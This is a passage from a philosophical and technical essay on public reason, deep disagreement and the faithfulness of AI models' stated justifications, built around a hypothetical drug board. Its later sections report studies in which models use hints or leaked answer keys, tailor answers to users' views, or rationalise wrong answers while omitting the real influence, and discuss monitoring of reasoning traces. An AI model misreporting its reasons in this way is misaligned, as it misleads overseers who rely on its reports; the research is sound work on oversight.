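The table shows how the tests apply to the drug board under the moderate approach, assuming that the dip is real and that the members have read the argument carefully and collected whatever files they could get. The standards the model's argument relies on count as the model's own, whether or not a model can really have standards.

| What the board lacked | Intelligible? | Accessible? | Shared? |
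|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the other hospitals | Yes | Yes, by the ordinary standards of cardiology | Yes, once the records confirm the link |
| The concept that picks out the dip | Only in outline | No, because the members can't apply any standard to a pattern they can't identify | No |
| The model's standard of evidence | Yes, if the members can follow the method and see that the model kept to it | No | No |
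| The model's way of weighing harms | Yes | Yes, if the common standards cover only evidence and inference; no, if they also cover how to weigh harms | The deaths are a shared reason for withdrawal, but the board doesn't accept that they outweigh the pain |

The missing concept does worst on the tests because the board members can't regard a reason as justified by anyone's standards until they know what the reason is. Public reason theorists had in mind disputes like those between believers and atheists, in which each side usually understands what the other is claiming. The board can see that a pattern in the charts would justify a warning if it regularly came before heart trouble, but it can't judge this particular pattern. The disagreement over deaths and pain does better on the tests because everyone understands what is at stake, even though it looks harder to resolve.

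### Consensus and convergence

Theorists disagree about which test a reason must pass to help justify a law. Consensus theorists, who are in the majority, require reasons that everyone shares or can at least assess by common standards. Convergence theorists, such as Gerald Gaus, allow each person to accept the law for her own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares convergence to a trade between someone with apples and someone with bananas. Each has a reason to accept the swap, and neither needs to know the other's reason.

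Suppose three members vote to withdraw the painkiller. The cardiologist has found an old trial that worries her, a pharmacist knows that a safer drug will go on sale in the spring, and the chair trusts the model because of its track record. On a convergence view, the decision could be justified to all three if each member's reason is sufficient for that member. A consensus theorist would look for an argument that all of them could assess, and would probably start with the old trial.

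Convergence requires each party to have a sufficient reason of its own, even when nobody shares the model's grounds. The members can't use the model's pattern as that reason. The chair's reason is the track record, which he can check.

Convergence also lets people object on grounds that others don't share. Critics say hardly any law would survive so many possible objections. Gaus replies that most people prefer a rule they consider second-best to no rule at all. A patient who thinks the board is too cautious may still be glad that it exists. Consensus theorists have the opposite difficulty, because people may share too few reasons to settle the question. Religious critics also complain that a ban on unshared reasons would require them to set aside their convictions whenever they discussed politics.

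*Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement* (Tyndal 2019) defends an intermediate position called soft convergence. People may rely on reasons that others don't share, but these reasons must satisfy shared standards of inference and evidence. The model's argument from four deaths could then count in favour of withdrawal, even though the board gives the deaths less weight. The dip itself couldn't count while the two sides disagreed about how to correct for chance findings. Which reasons count therefore depends heavily on whether people can settle disputes about the standards themselves.

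### Arguments the speaker does not hold

A model could avoid some of these difficulties by arguing from premises that the board already accepts. Suppose it bases its recommendation on the dip but tells the cardiologist that the painkiller is chemically similar to a drug her board withdrew ten years ago, and she is convinced. Public reason theorists have discussed whether a speaker may argue this way, because convergence seems to allow it. If each person can have a different reason, a politician could offer every voter an argument that the politician thinks is bad.

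Jonathan Quong, a consensus theorist, proposes a principle of sincerity to rule this out. A person may endorse a proposal only if she reasonably believes that she is justified in endorsing it and that the other party is too. In politics, she may offer only arguments she reasonably believes the other party would be justified in accepting. Quong thinks this principle separates public reasoning from manipulation and that citizens who respect each other will follow it. He also thinks it defeats the convergence view because, in his view, we can't sincerely believe that others are justified in accepting our proposals unless we rest them on public reasons alone.

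Tyndal grants that sincerity matters but rejects this last step, because proposing a policy is different from demanding that people obey it. Someone who explains her religious grounds for a law is showing others what moves her, and they remain free to turn the law down. In Tyndal's example of real manipulation, Ari tells Sky that her existing beliefs commit her to his policy, even though he knows that those beliefs are poorly formed and that the inference from them is invalid. This is wrong, but Ari could do the same with reasons that everyone shares, so a ban on unshared reasons wouldn't prevent it.

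A person can honestly use an argument they don't hold. Rawls allowed "reasoning by conjecture", in which someone argues from another person's moral or religious outlook and both people know it. By this standard, the model may mention the chemical similarity if it is good evidence of danger and the model adds that its own recommendation rests on something else. If the model has information showing that the similarity is not evidence of danger, it is in Ari's position.

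The similarity might also be decent evidence, but the model offers it without mentioning the dip. A voter persuaded this way may not have lost much, since she now has a good argument for her vote. The cardiologist has lost more, because she asked for the model's grounds partly to find out how it reaches its recommendations, and she will now check the wrong thing next time.

A model can be insincere only if it has beliefs. If it has none, the duty of sincerity presumably falls on the company that built it. The company could violate that duty by training the model to give each audience whatever argument that audience finds convincing, regardless of whether the argument is good.

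### Citizens, laws and technical advice

Someone could object that theories of public reason have little to do with a drug board. Rawls applied his theory to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, but the board is deciding about one painkiller. Tyndal's argument concerns ordinary citizens and leaves open whether officials have different duties. The model also doesn't coerce anybody, since the board can ignore its advice.

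The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that nearly all defenders of public reason assume some people will disagree deeply even when they reason well. Without this assumption, it's difficult to see why political principles should have to be acceptable to others as well as true. Disagreement about potassium seems different, because a dip in potassium either predicts heart trouble or doesn't. Patients might reasonably prefer a board that gets this right to one whose arguments they can follow.

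The best reply is that oversight bodies exercise authority on behalf of other people. The board, unlike the model, can take the painkiller off the market, and a pharmacist who kept selling it would be breaking the law. Even if the model owes the board nothing, the board owes the patients and the manufacturer a justification, so it needs reasons from the model that it can pass on to them. Several theorists already apply public justification more widely than Rawls did. Quong applies it to ordinary laws and Gaus to the moral demands that people make of each other, while Seth Lazar and Michael Da Silva have applied public reason to AI.

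This reply applies better to regulators than to some other overseers. An outside auditor who writes a report for an AI company isn't coercing anyone. The company's own safety board has authority mainly over employees, though when it approves the release of a dangerous model, it imposes a risk on strangers who had no say.

The reply also doesn't mean that every patient must be able to follow the cardiology. Citizens can have sufficient reason to endorse a law that lets a board act on clinical trials they couldn't read, because they can look at how the board chooses its members and what happens when it makes mistakes. Perhaps they could also endorse a law that lets the board act on a model's track record. But a record of accurate warnings is evidence only about matters like whether the dip predicts heart trouble. Reasonable people differ on how much pain people should bear to prevent four deaths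 a year, and if the board adopts the model's answer to that question without noticing, nobody will have justified that answer to the patients.

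## What if the two sides differ on what counts as good reasoning?

If the drug board rejects the model's way of correcting for chance findings, the argument about the dip is not accessible to its members. The model could try to fix this by adding its method as a premise and asking the board to accept it. A dialogue by Lewis Carroll shows why this may not be enough.

### Carroll's regress

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise picks out two steps and a conclusion from a proof in Euclid:

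- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are each equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

Someone could doubt A or B and still agree that Z follows from them. The Tortoise instead asks Achilles to treat him as a reader who accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another hypothetical claim, so Achilles adds it as D. The Tortoise accepts D too, but still asks why he should accept Z. Some months later, they have reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

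Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. On a common reading, given in Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The Tortoise keeps turning rules, which you use, into premises, which you accept. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

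Unlike the Tortoise, the drug board's members accept ordinary logic. Suppose they grant that the dip came before heart trouble in the records and that this finding survived the model's correction for chance. If they also accepted the model's premise that any finding which survives the correction is evidence of danger, they would conclude that this one is. Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, makes a similar point about everyday arguments. You can always make an argument valid by adding a premise that links its other premises to its conclusion, and then you can stop. He adds that writing out the principle behind an argument is often useful because the principle may turn out to be false.

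So the extra premise shows the board members exactly what they are rejecting but gives them no reason to accept it. The regress becomes a more direct problem if the model's method is a skill. The members might believe an accurate description of how the model weighs a dozen small shifts in a patient's readings and still be unable to weigh similar shifts in the next patient.

### Where argument runs out

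Fogelin's 1985 essay is about what people must share before they can argue. He imagines a man who takes a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. Someone tells him to leave the supermarket until last, because the ice cream will melt. He says that traffic that way is terrible at this hour, and the other person reminds him that it's Saturday. Each reply works because both people know the local roads and don't want the ice cream to melt, though neither mentions these shared assumptions.

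Fogelin calls an argument normal when the people in it share many beliefs and preferences, as well as procedures for settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up. In a deep disagreement, the two sides' underlying principles clash. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and careful, and they may agree on all the facts. Fogelin's example is a dispute over affirmative action quotas, in which one side assumes that only individuals can have moral claims and the other that social groups can have them too. More history or statistics won't settle this. Fogelin concludes that argument becomes impossible as the shared background disappears, because people who claim to have proved something are appealing to common ground they don't have.

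He credits this thesis to *On Certainty*, a collection of notes Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote at the end of his life. Wittgenstein compares some propositions to hinges, which must stay put for our questions and doubts to turn. He also imagines people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. If we call them wrong, we judge their practice by the standards of ours. Wittgenstein would give them reasons, but he writes that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion."

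In *What are Deep Disagreements?*, Arroyo (2024) argues that Fogelin's essay contains two models of deep disagreement, which Fogelin seems to have combined without noticing. Fogelin does write about both clashing principles and whole systems of beliefs and habits that support each other. If a board disagreed with its model over only one principle, it could presumably isolate the problem and keep using the model for other work. Fogelin says that a person whose religious views strike us as mad may still be an expert on short-term leases.

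Richard Feldman, one of Fogelin's best-known critics, argued that people in a deep disagreement can still respond rationally by suspending judgement. Henderson (2020) points out that this answers only one reading of Fogelin, and that another reading is mainly about the role of common ground in argument. Also, if the drug board suspended judgement, it would still have to decide whether to withdraw the painkiller, which stays on sale until it does.

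The dispute over the dip may not be deep. The board requires hypotheses in advance to avoid flukes, and the model corrects for chance for the same reason. The two sides could apply both methods to old records and count how many later disasters each would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. But a strict member might object that this is another search through old data, which the rules give her reason to distrust. If she rejects every such test, the two sides no longer share a procedure for settling the matter, and Fogelin's description begins to apply.

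### Hinges and principles

Philosophers disagree about what is in dispute in a deep disagreement. In *What is Deep Disagreement?*, Ranalli (2018) compares two answers using a dispute between Henry, who thinks the Earth is at most 6,000 years old, and his neighbour Richard, who accepts the scientific account. A good theory should allow that they really disagree and that each thinks he is giving reasons. It should also explain why their dispute persists and why it spreads to many other topics, such as fossils and God.

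On the account inspired by Wittgenstein, the two sides disagree over hinge commitments, which are the background presuppositions of an inquiry or a view of the world, such as that memory is reliable or that the Earth has existed for more than three minutes. A geologist who dates a rock relies on the Earth having a long past, so it's hard to see how dating rocks could give someone who denies that a reason to accept it. On some versions of the account, hinges are neither justified nor unjustified, and the disagreement can't be rationally resolved. On others, hinges are rules that can't be true or false. Ranalli points out that people can't believe something that is neither true nor false, so on these versions Henry and Richard wouldn't have conflicting beliefs about their hinges.

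On the rival account, they disagree over fundamental epistemic principles, which specify what counts as evidence for a claim or how to weigh different pieces of evidence. Henry dates the Earth by reading scripture literally, while Richard infers its age from rocks and fossils. Ranalli thinks this account is better overall but doesn't explain the variety of deep disagreements well. The dispute over quotas, for instance, doesn't seem to depend on a principle about evidence.

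The account based on principles fits the drug board more naturally. The members and the model both take for granted that hospital records broadly reflect what happened to patients, so they share the obvious hinges. They differ over whether a pattern that nobody predicted can count as evidence. They can at least discuss this, though the strict member's objection shows how hard it can be to defend a principle about evidence without relying on it.

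Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, thinks both accounts assume too readily that people reason in the same way from different starting points. On Wee's view, the two sides can have different paradigms, or central examples, of a basic concept such as evidence. For example, some parents notice the first signs of autism in their child shortly after a vaccination. A scientist answers that autism is equally common among unvaccinated children. A vaccine sceptic takes the parents' experience as the clearest example of evidence, so she decides the statistics must be missing something. She and the scientist both use the word "evidence" and roughly understand each other, so they can easily overlook how differently they use it.

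The cardiologist's paradigm of good evidence may be the patient in front of her, whose potassium dipped and recovered and who then went home well, while the model relies on a small difference in frequency across thousands of records. She still differs from the vaccine sceptic, because she accepts statistics from trials and has good grounds for worrying about flukes. But she would be much closer to the sceptic's position if someone showed her that the finding was sound and she still dismissed it because her own patients had been fine.

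### Reasons for optimism

There may be a limit to how much the two sides can differ. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) argues against the idea that people could have entirely different conceptual schemes, or ways of organising experience. He identifies different schemes with languages that can't be translated into each other, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. In his view, we understand truth, as applied to a language, only through translation into a language we know, so we couldn't recognise such a scheme if we met one.

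Smaller differences are possible, but we can identify them only against a background of agreement. In Davidson's example, a two-masted boat called a ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you and hasn't made a mistake about the boat. To work this out, you have to assume most of his beliefs are true. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks we must make it to understand anyone.

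On Davidson's view, the board couldn't recognise the model's text as an argument if the reasoning in it were wholly unlike their own. His example also suggests that when the model doesn't count many of the dips the members find on the charts, they should suspect that it uses the word "dip" more narrowly than they do before they conclude that it misread the charts.

This doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular method. The members and the model could agree about kidneys, painkillers and most of statistics and still differ over unplanned searches. Godden and Brenner (2010), in *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*, locate deep disagreements in cases like this, where people use an expression in partly the same way. Two people might agree on what follows if a drug is dangerous but not on what would count as evidence that it is. Godden and Brenner also cite Peter Hacker's reply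 to Davidson, which compares having different concepts to using different measures, and making different judgements to getting different measurements. Two people who get different lengths for a table may have read the tape differently, or one may be using inches and the other centimetres, and we can often tell which.

Alasdair MacIntyre was more interested in how one side could rationally win. He wrote about traditions of inquiry, each with its own standards of rationality, and about the crises in which people lose confidence in theirs. In a passage from 1977 quoted in *More about MacIntyre* (2006), he says that such a crisis ends with a new narrative that lets people understand both how they could sensibly have held their old beliefs and how those beliefs misled them so badly.

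Suppose the board once kept a drug on sale while it waited for a trial, and the trial missed a fatal side effect too rare to show up among 2,000 patients. Many people died before anyone noticed, and the members already regard this as their worst failure. The model could show that a search of the records would have revealed the danger two years earlier, and explain why the board's rule, which is good at preventing false alarms, is bad at detecting rare harms. The members would then have a reason to revise the rule that didn't depend on first accepting the model's method. The board could argue against the model's method in the same way if it could show that the method had produced a series of false alarms and explain why.

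MacIntyre's critics doubt that this escapes relativism. According to *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015), which rejects the criticism, they say his theory either contradicts his own account of rationality or depends on the standards of his own tradition. The board faces a smaller version of the problem, because the model's explanation will persuade only members who count the deaths as a failure of the rule rather than as bad luck.

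In his theory of entitlement, Crispin Wright argues instead that people can be rationally entitled to trust a hinge without evidence for it, as long as they have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on presuppositions that were no more secure. The board is entitled to trust hospital records in general, because checking them would mean relying on other records. It would lose that entitlement for one hospital if it learned that the laboratory there had mislabelled its samples. Since people can gain or lose entitlements, reason can have some bearing on hinges, though two sides might each be entitled to a different one. The theory gives little support for trusting the model's correction for chance without evidence, because people can check how well the correction works.

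### How far this applies to language models

Fogelin, Davidson and the others were writing about people, so extending their arguments to language models takes further assumptions. The case for common ground between models and overseers starts with training. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks, court judgments and medical papers, so they pick up the forms of argument that people use. Davidson's argument also supports common ground, since overseers can usually understand what a model writes.

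Still, human writing contains more than one standard of good reasoning. Henry and Richard could both be in the training data, along with the vaccine sceptic and the cardiologist, and a model can write like any of them. Charity could also mislead an overseer. A charitable reader assumes that a speaker holds most of what she says to be true, and it's unclear whether a language model holds anything true. A board that reads the model's text charitably will find a lot of agreement in it, but the process that produced the recommendation may have relied on something else.

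A model's standards of reasoning may diverge from its overseers' because of the training it receives after learning from text. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends on correct predictions, the model may come to rely on clues that experts in any human field would not recognise as evidence. If the score depends on whether people like the answers, the model may learn to present arguments that meet their standards, whatever its recommendation was based on. In that case, its stated standards would stay close to the board's while the ones it used became increasingly different.

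The standards could also diverge because the model draws on more evidence, but more evidence doesn't by itself mean a different standard. If the model applies a textbook method to records from forty hospitals, the board can hire statisticians to repeat the analysis, even though none of them could read all the records. The standards differ only if the model weighs the evidence in a way that the board's own principles don't support. The model might also be unable to describe how it weighs the evidence. The cardiologist can't fully describe how she reads a chart either, but her colleagues had similar training and can often tell when she has made a mistake.

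In an experiment on moral dilemmas by Henselmans and colleagues, a judge model could sort models' arguments into types from a catalogue of human argument. This suggests that models write arguments in familiar forms. But a judge with a fixed catalogue may find a familiar type in almost anything, and a familiar form doesn't show that human overseers would share the standards behind the argument.

A more direct test would give cardiologists and a model the same sets of evidence and change one feature at a time, such as whether the researchers wrote down their hypothesis in advance or found the pattern by searching. The experimenters could then compare how much each change affected the verdicts, without relying on anyone's account of their own standards. They would also need to repeat each question in different words. If the model's verdicts changed with the wording, it might have no stable standard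 of evidence for the board to accept or reject.

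## Must the stated justification be what produced the output, and how often is it?

The experiment with the cardiologists would avoid asking the model about its own standards. Asking would be quicker, but a model can misdescribe how it reached even a correct answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this by asking the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and tracing which of its internal features, or recognisable patterns of activity, led to the answer 95. Two routes ran in parallel. One produced a rough estimate that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

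The researchers tested part of this account by changing the model's internal activity. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed the year in a journal citation. When they replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Their tools capture only some of what happens inside a model, and the researchers chose examples where the tools worked well. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a different process.

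The schoolbook description is a good justification for the answer 95, because anyone who knows the method can check each step, but it is a poor explanation of why the model gave that answer. This could matter if the model started making mistakes. Suppose its rough estimate had been 89. It would then have answered 85, the closest number ending in 5. Someone who believed the model's description would think it had failed to carry the 1, and would trust it with sums that need no carrying, such as 31 + 42. But a bad estimate can make those answers wrong too. If the estimate for 31 + 42 were 79, the model would answer 83, the closest number ending in 3, instead of 73.

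### When faithfulness matters

A whole explanation can be more or less faithful to what produced the output. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give a stricter definition for a single written step. The step is faithful only if the model's internal activity represents what the step describes and this representation helps cause the output. So when the drug board's model writes that it is relying on the potassium dip, that step is faithful only if something inside the model represents the dip and that representation helps cause the recommendation.

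If the board can check the claim about the dip itself, it doesn't need the argument to be faithful. Faithfulness matters when the board wants to predict what the model will do next. Suppose, as before, that the board's instructions mentioned the chair's worry about kidney patients, so that either the worry or the dip could have produced the recommendation. With the next drug, the board's files might show a dip in a group of patients nobody has worried about, and only a model that relies on dips would warn the board. The chair might also worry about a group with no dip, and then only a model that responds to the chair's worries would recommend withdrawal. If the worry and the dip always occurred together, the board could never tell the two models apart, but it wouldn't need to because they would make the same recommendations.

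Faithfulness also matters when some grounds for a decision are forbidden. Suppose Herbert's hiring system, which left April off its list, gave the justification that she lacks a licence the job requires. Suppose also that she does lack it, but the system left her out because she is a Black woman and would have listed a white man without the licence. The stated justification would be sound on its merits, but April would still have a complaint. Her complaint wouldn't depend on any prediction, because she would have it even if Herbert never used the system again. Courts that review official decisions are wary of after-the-fact grounds for similar reasons.

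### The hint test

Researchers usually can't trace a model's reasoning as closely as the Anthropic team traced a sum. But they can add something that influences the answer and check whether the model mentions it. The most common test of this kind works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
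3. Set aside the questions on which the model doesn't switch to C.
4. Read the remaining traces. A trace scores 1 if it mentions the hint and 0 if it doesn't, and the model's score is the average.

In April 2025, Anthropic published results on how often two models mentioned a hint they had used, with a method from a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For more worrying hints, which told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

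These percentages cover only the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer. If a model answers 1,000 questions and the hint changes 200 of its answers, a score of 25% means that 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint. The other 800 traces could be entirely faithful or made up, and the score would be the same.

Anthropic also tried to improve the score by training Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, where it would need its trace more. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of their traces. Instead, they often argued that the wrong answer was right. In the company's illustration,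 a model sees a hint that fish increases the risk of cancer and argues at length that it does, without mentioning the hint.

Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in the test: quizzes with planted hints are artificial, and its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a reasoning trace. Random variation is another weakness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical prompt. Suppose a model would switch to C on 3% of questions by chance, and switches on 30% when it sees the hint. About a tenth of the switches would then have nothing to do with the hint, and a faithful trace would rightly omit it.

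The scores also depend on which model judges the traces. People who repeated the test in 2026 couldn't reproduce R1's score, partly because their judge model rated R1's traces as much more faithful. With an older judge, they got a figure close to Anthropic's. They also found that newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often. The 2025 percentages therefore show that models can use a hint and leave it out of a long trace, but they are a poor estimate of how often a current model does so.

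A board may never see the trace, so it also matters whether a hint mentioned in the trace is mentioned in the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 openly available models 498 questions with misleading hints, and searched the traces and the visible answers separately for words connected with each hint. Of the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, 55.4% had such words only in the trace, 32.4% in both the trace and the answer, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. Someone who read only the answers would have found a sign of the hint in about a third of these cases.

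Models were more open about following the professor than about using hints they weren't supposed to have. They mentioned the professor in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but they mentioned hints such as a leaked answer key only in the trace in 62.7% of cases. The share of cases with a mention only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers.

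Searching for words is crude, because a trace can run to thousands of words and a term like "source" or "pattern" might appear in it for unrelated reasons. This may be part of why Young found signs of the hint in 88% of traces, far more than Anthropic's scores would suggest. Young also cites a companion study in which the choice of classifier alone shifted measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. Some of the silent cases may be ordinary mistakes, because a model can pick the hinted option without being influenced by the hint. But the gap between traces and answers is large enough that better detection probably wouldn't remove it. If the chair's worry influenced the drug board's model, the members are more likely to find evidence of this in the trace than in the stated justification.

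### Unfaithful or incomplete

A trace that leaves out the hint may still describe much of the reasoning correctly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats every omission as unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of internal values, so any description of it in ordinary sentences must be selective.

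They first ran the hint test on three small models, which left out the hint in at least 80% of cases on every set of questions. They then tested whether the traces that failed had still affected the answers. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20% of the failing traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. In another test, they altered the model to erase the information in a single written step. For one of the models, at least half of the failing traces they could test this way contained a step whose erasure changed the answer.

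One of their tests separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace the model writes. The researchers combined questions and traces from different runs. For example, a model might give option C a probability of 10% when it reads the plain question followed by the trace it wrote for that question. If adding the hint to the question while keeping the same trace raises the probability to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If the plain question followed by the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint gives a probability of 35%, the effect through the trace is 25 points, even though that trace never mentions the hint.

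Zaman and Srivastava found an effect of this second sort in all three small models, on every set of questions, when the hint was a professor's opinion. They also found it in several settings with two larger models, but for one of those models, Qwen-3-32B, the written steps made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the question's metadata. When the judge model they used to detect mentions of the hint reported one, it was right only 36% of the time. But the findings held when they repeated the first two tests on traces that contained no word from the hint.

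So a trace that leaves out an influence on the answer can still be part of what produced it. Such a trace is better than a story made up afterwards, but it may still mislead. The Anthropic team that studied addition also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't compute directly. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards from the 4, chose a cosine of about 0.8 because 5 times 0.8 is 4, and presented this figure as a step towards the answer. The written 0.8 did help to produce the final answer, so it would count as a working part of the reasoning in a test of causes. But a reader would assume that the model got 0.8 by computing the cosine, when it had derived the figure from the user's answer.

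When a hint works less obviously, every step the model writes might be accurate. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several possibilities, including a bias that builds up mostly silently over many sentences, and proposes rerunning the model from different points in its trace to find where the hint had its effect. The chair's worry might lead the drug board's model to look at kidney patients first, and everything it then wrote about their potassium could be true.

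Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often leave out a hint because they write only one version of their reasoning. They generated 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a smaller batch would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% in a batch of 16. A model could reach that figure even if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89%. The board, which normally sees one trace, would then have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

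The two researchers reply that the chance hardly rose for hints in metadata or hints marked with black squares, which they think would be odd if mentions were random. But the chance would also hardly rise if mentions were random and the rate was close to zero, so the result may show only that models mention professors more readily than metadata.

How serious an omission is depends on what the overseer wants the trace for. A trace that reports the main factors but leaves out a minor one can be very useful for predicting the model's next answer, but not for checking whether the model relied on forbidden grounds, because the missing factor may be a forbidden one. April's complaint would be just as strong if the system had left out her race to save space.

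### Prediction and forbidden grounds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) tests more directly whether explanations help with prediction. In this evaluation of 18 leading models, conducted outside the companies that built them, a second model tried to predict how each model would behave, once with that model's explanation of an earlier answer and once without it. If the explanation contains real information about how the model decides, it should improve the predictions.

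Explanations improved the predictions for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Using reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusion. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family did better than smaller ones, but the researchers found no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

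This is good evidence against the view that models' explanations are uninformative. But even for the best models, the explanations leave about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. A test of average predictive accuracy can also miss a rare influence. Suppose Herbert's system used race only to break ties, in one application out of fifty. Someone could still predict nearly all of its decisions from explanations that never mentioned race.

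Research on tailored answers comes closer to the problem of forbidden grounds. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 openly available models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave each model a clue about the user's outlook, such as that the user was liberal or conservative. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material like emails or a browser history, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a search or some other tool. The researchers then measured how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that agreed with the user's outlook.

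This is a stricter requirement than mentioning the clue. A trace could note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without connecting the two. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the outlook from raw material, and also when the clue came through a tool. The difference between tools and user messages ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

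The absolute rates depend on the judge model, since a second judge gave higher figures for every model. An answer can also agree with the user by coincidence, though Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only questions on which the model took no firm position without the clue. The comparison between tools and user messages is more reliable because the clue was worded identically in both.

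A drug board might let its model search the members' emails for background. If the emails show that most members favour caution, the model might recommend withdrawal for that reason but cite the dip, and its trace might not record the emails' influence. The board would then be treating its own opinion as independent advice. The members' preferences could influence the answer without anyone getting a fact wrong, because the question is whether patients should put up with more pain to prevent a few deaths.

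### Faithfulness and monitorability

For some purposes, an overseer only needs to know what a model is doing, not why. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell this from the model's reasoning, actions and outputs. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report OpenAI's claim that its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running. A monitor can catch an agent that writes down its next step, even if the trace omits what led the agent to take it.

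Some researchers have used faithfulness tests as a stand-in for monitorability. Guan and colleagues measured the monitors directly in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's reports build on their work and compare monitors that see only a model's actions, only its trace, or both. If a monitor caught 60 out of 100 harmful acts from the actions alone and 85 when it could also read the trace, access to the trace would have helped it catch 25 more. This can be calculated without settling whether the trace was faithful.

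A trace can also be faithful without being much use to a monitor. Suppose the drug board's model relied on the unfamiliar pattern of a dip and a dozen small shifts, and its trace described this accurately. The board members still couldn't pick out the pattern on a chart, so they couldn't tell whether the model was right that a particular patient had it.

Li and colleagues have some evidence of this kind of failure from computer security. They asked DeepSeek-14B whether each of 200 programs contained a vulnerability, and suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with identifying one. This changed the verdict in 15 out of 59 cases, while suppressing randomly chosen patterns changed it in between 5 and 11. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the identification step in the traces corresponds to something that influences the answer.

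Next they used three OpenAI models as a jury to label each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. They gave the jury the program, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Its labels exactly matched those of human experts on 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched on 53%. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

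In one case, the model argued that a program reserved too little memory because the function that measured a piece of text stopped at a special character and the functions that copied it did not. The jury unanimously accepted this argument, but two human reviewers rejected it because all of these functions stop at the same character. The jury members had every document they could have asked for and had probably seen the relevant facts about these common functions in training, but they didn't apply them. A better jury might have done well with the same traces, so whether a model is monitorable depends on who is monitoring it.

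In their other study, Li and colleagues gave the model hints from an authority. A monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the trace hadn't clearly added anything. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity didn't reveal a compact mechanism behind the effect, either because the mechanism is spread out or because the methods missed it. In either case, the monitor's success left open whether the traces were faithful.

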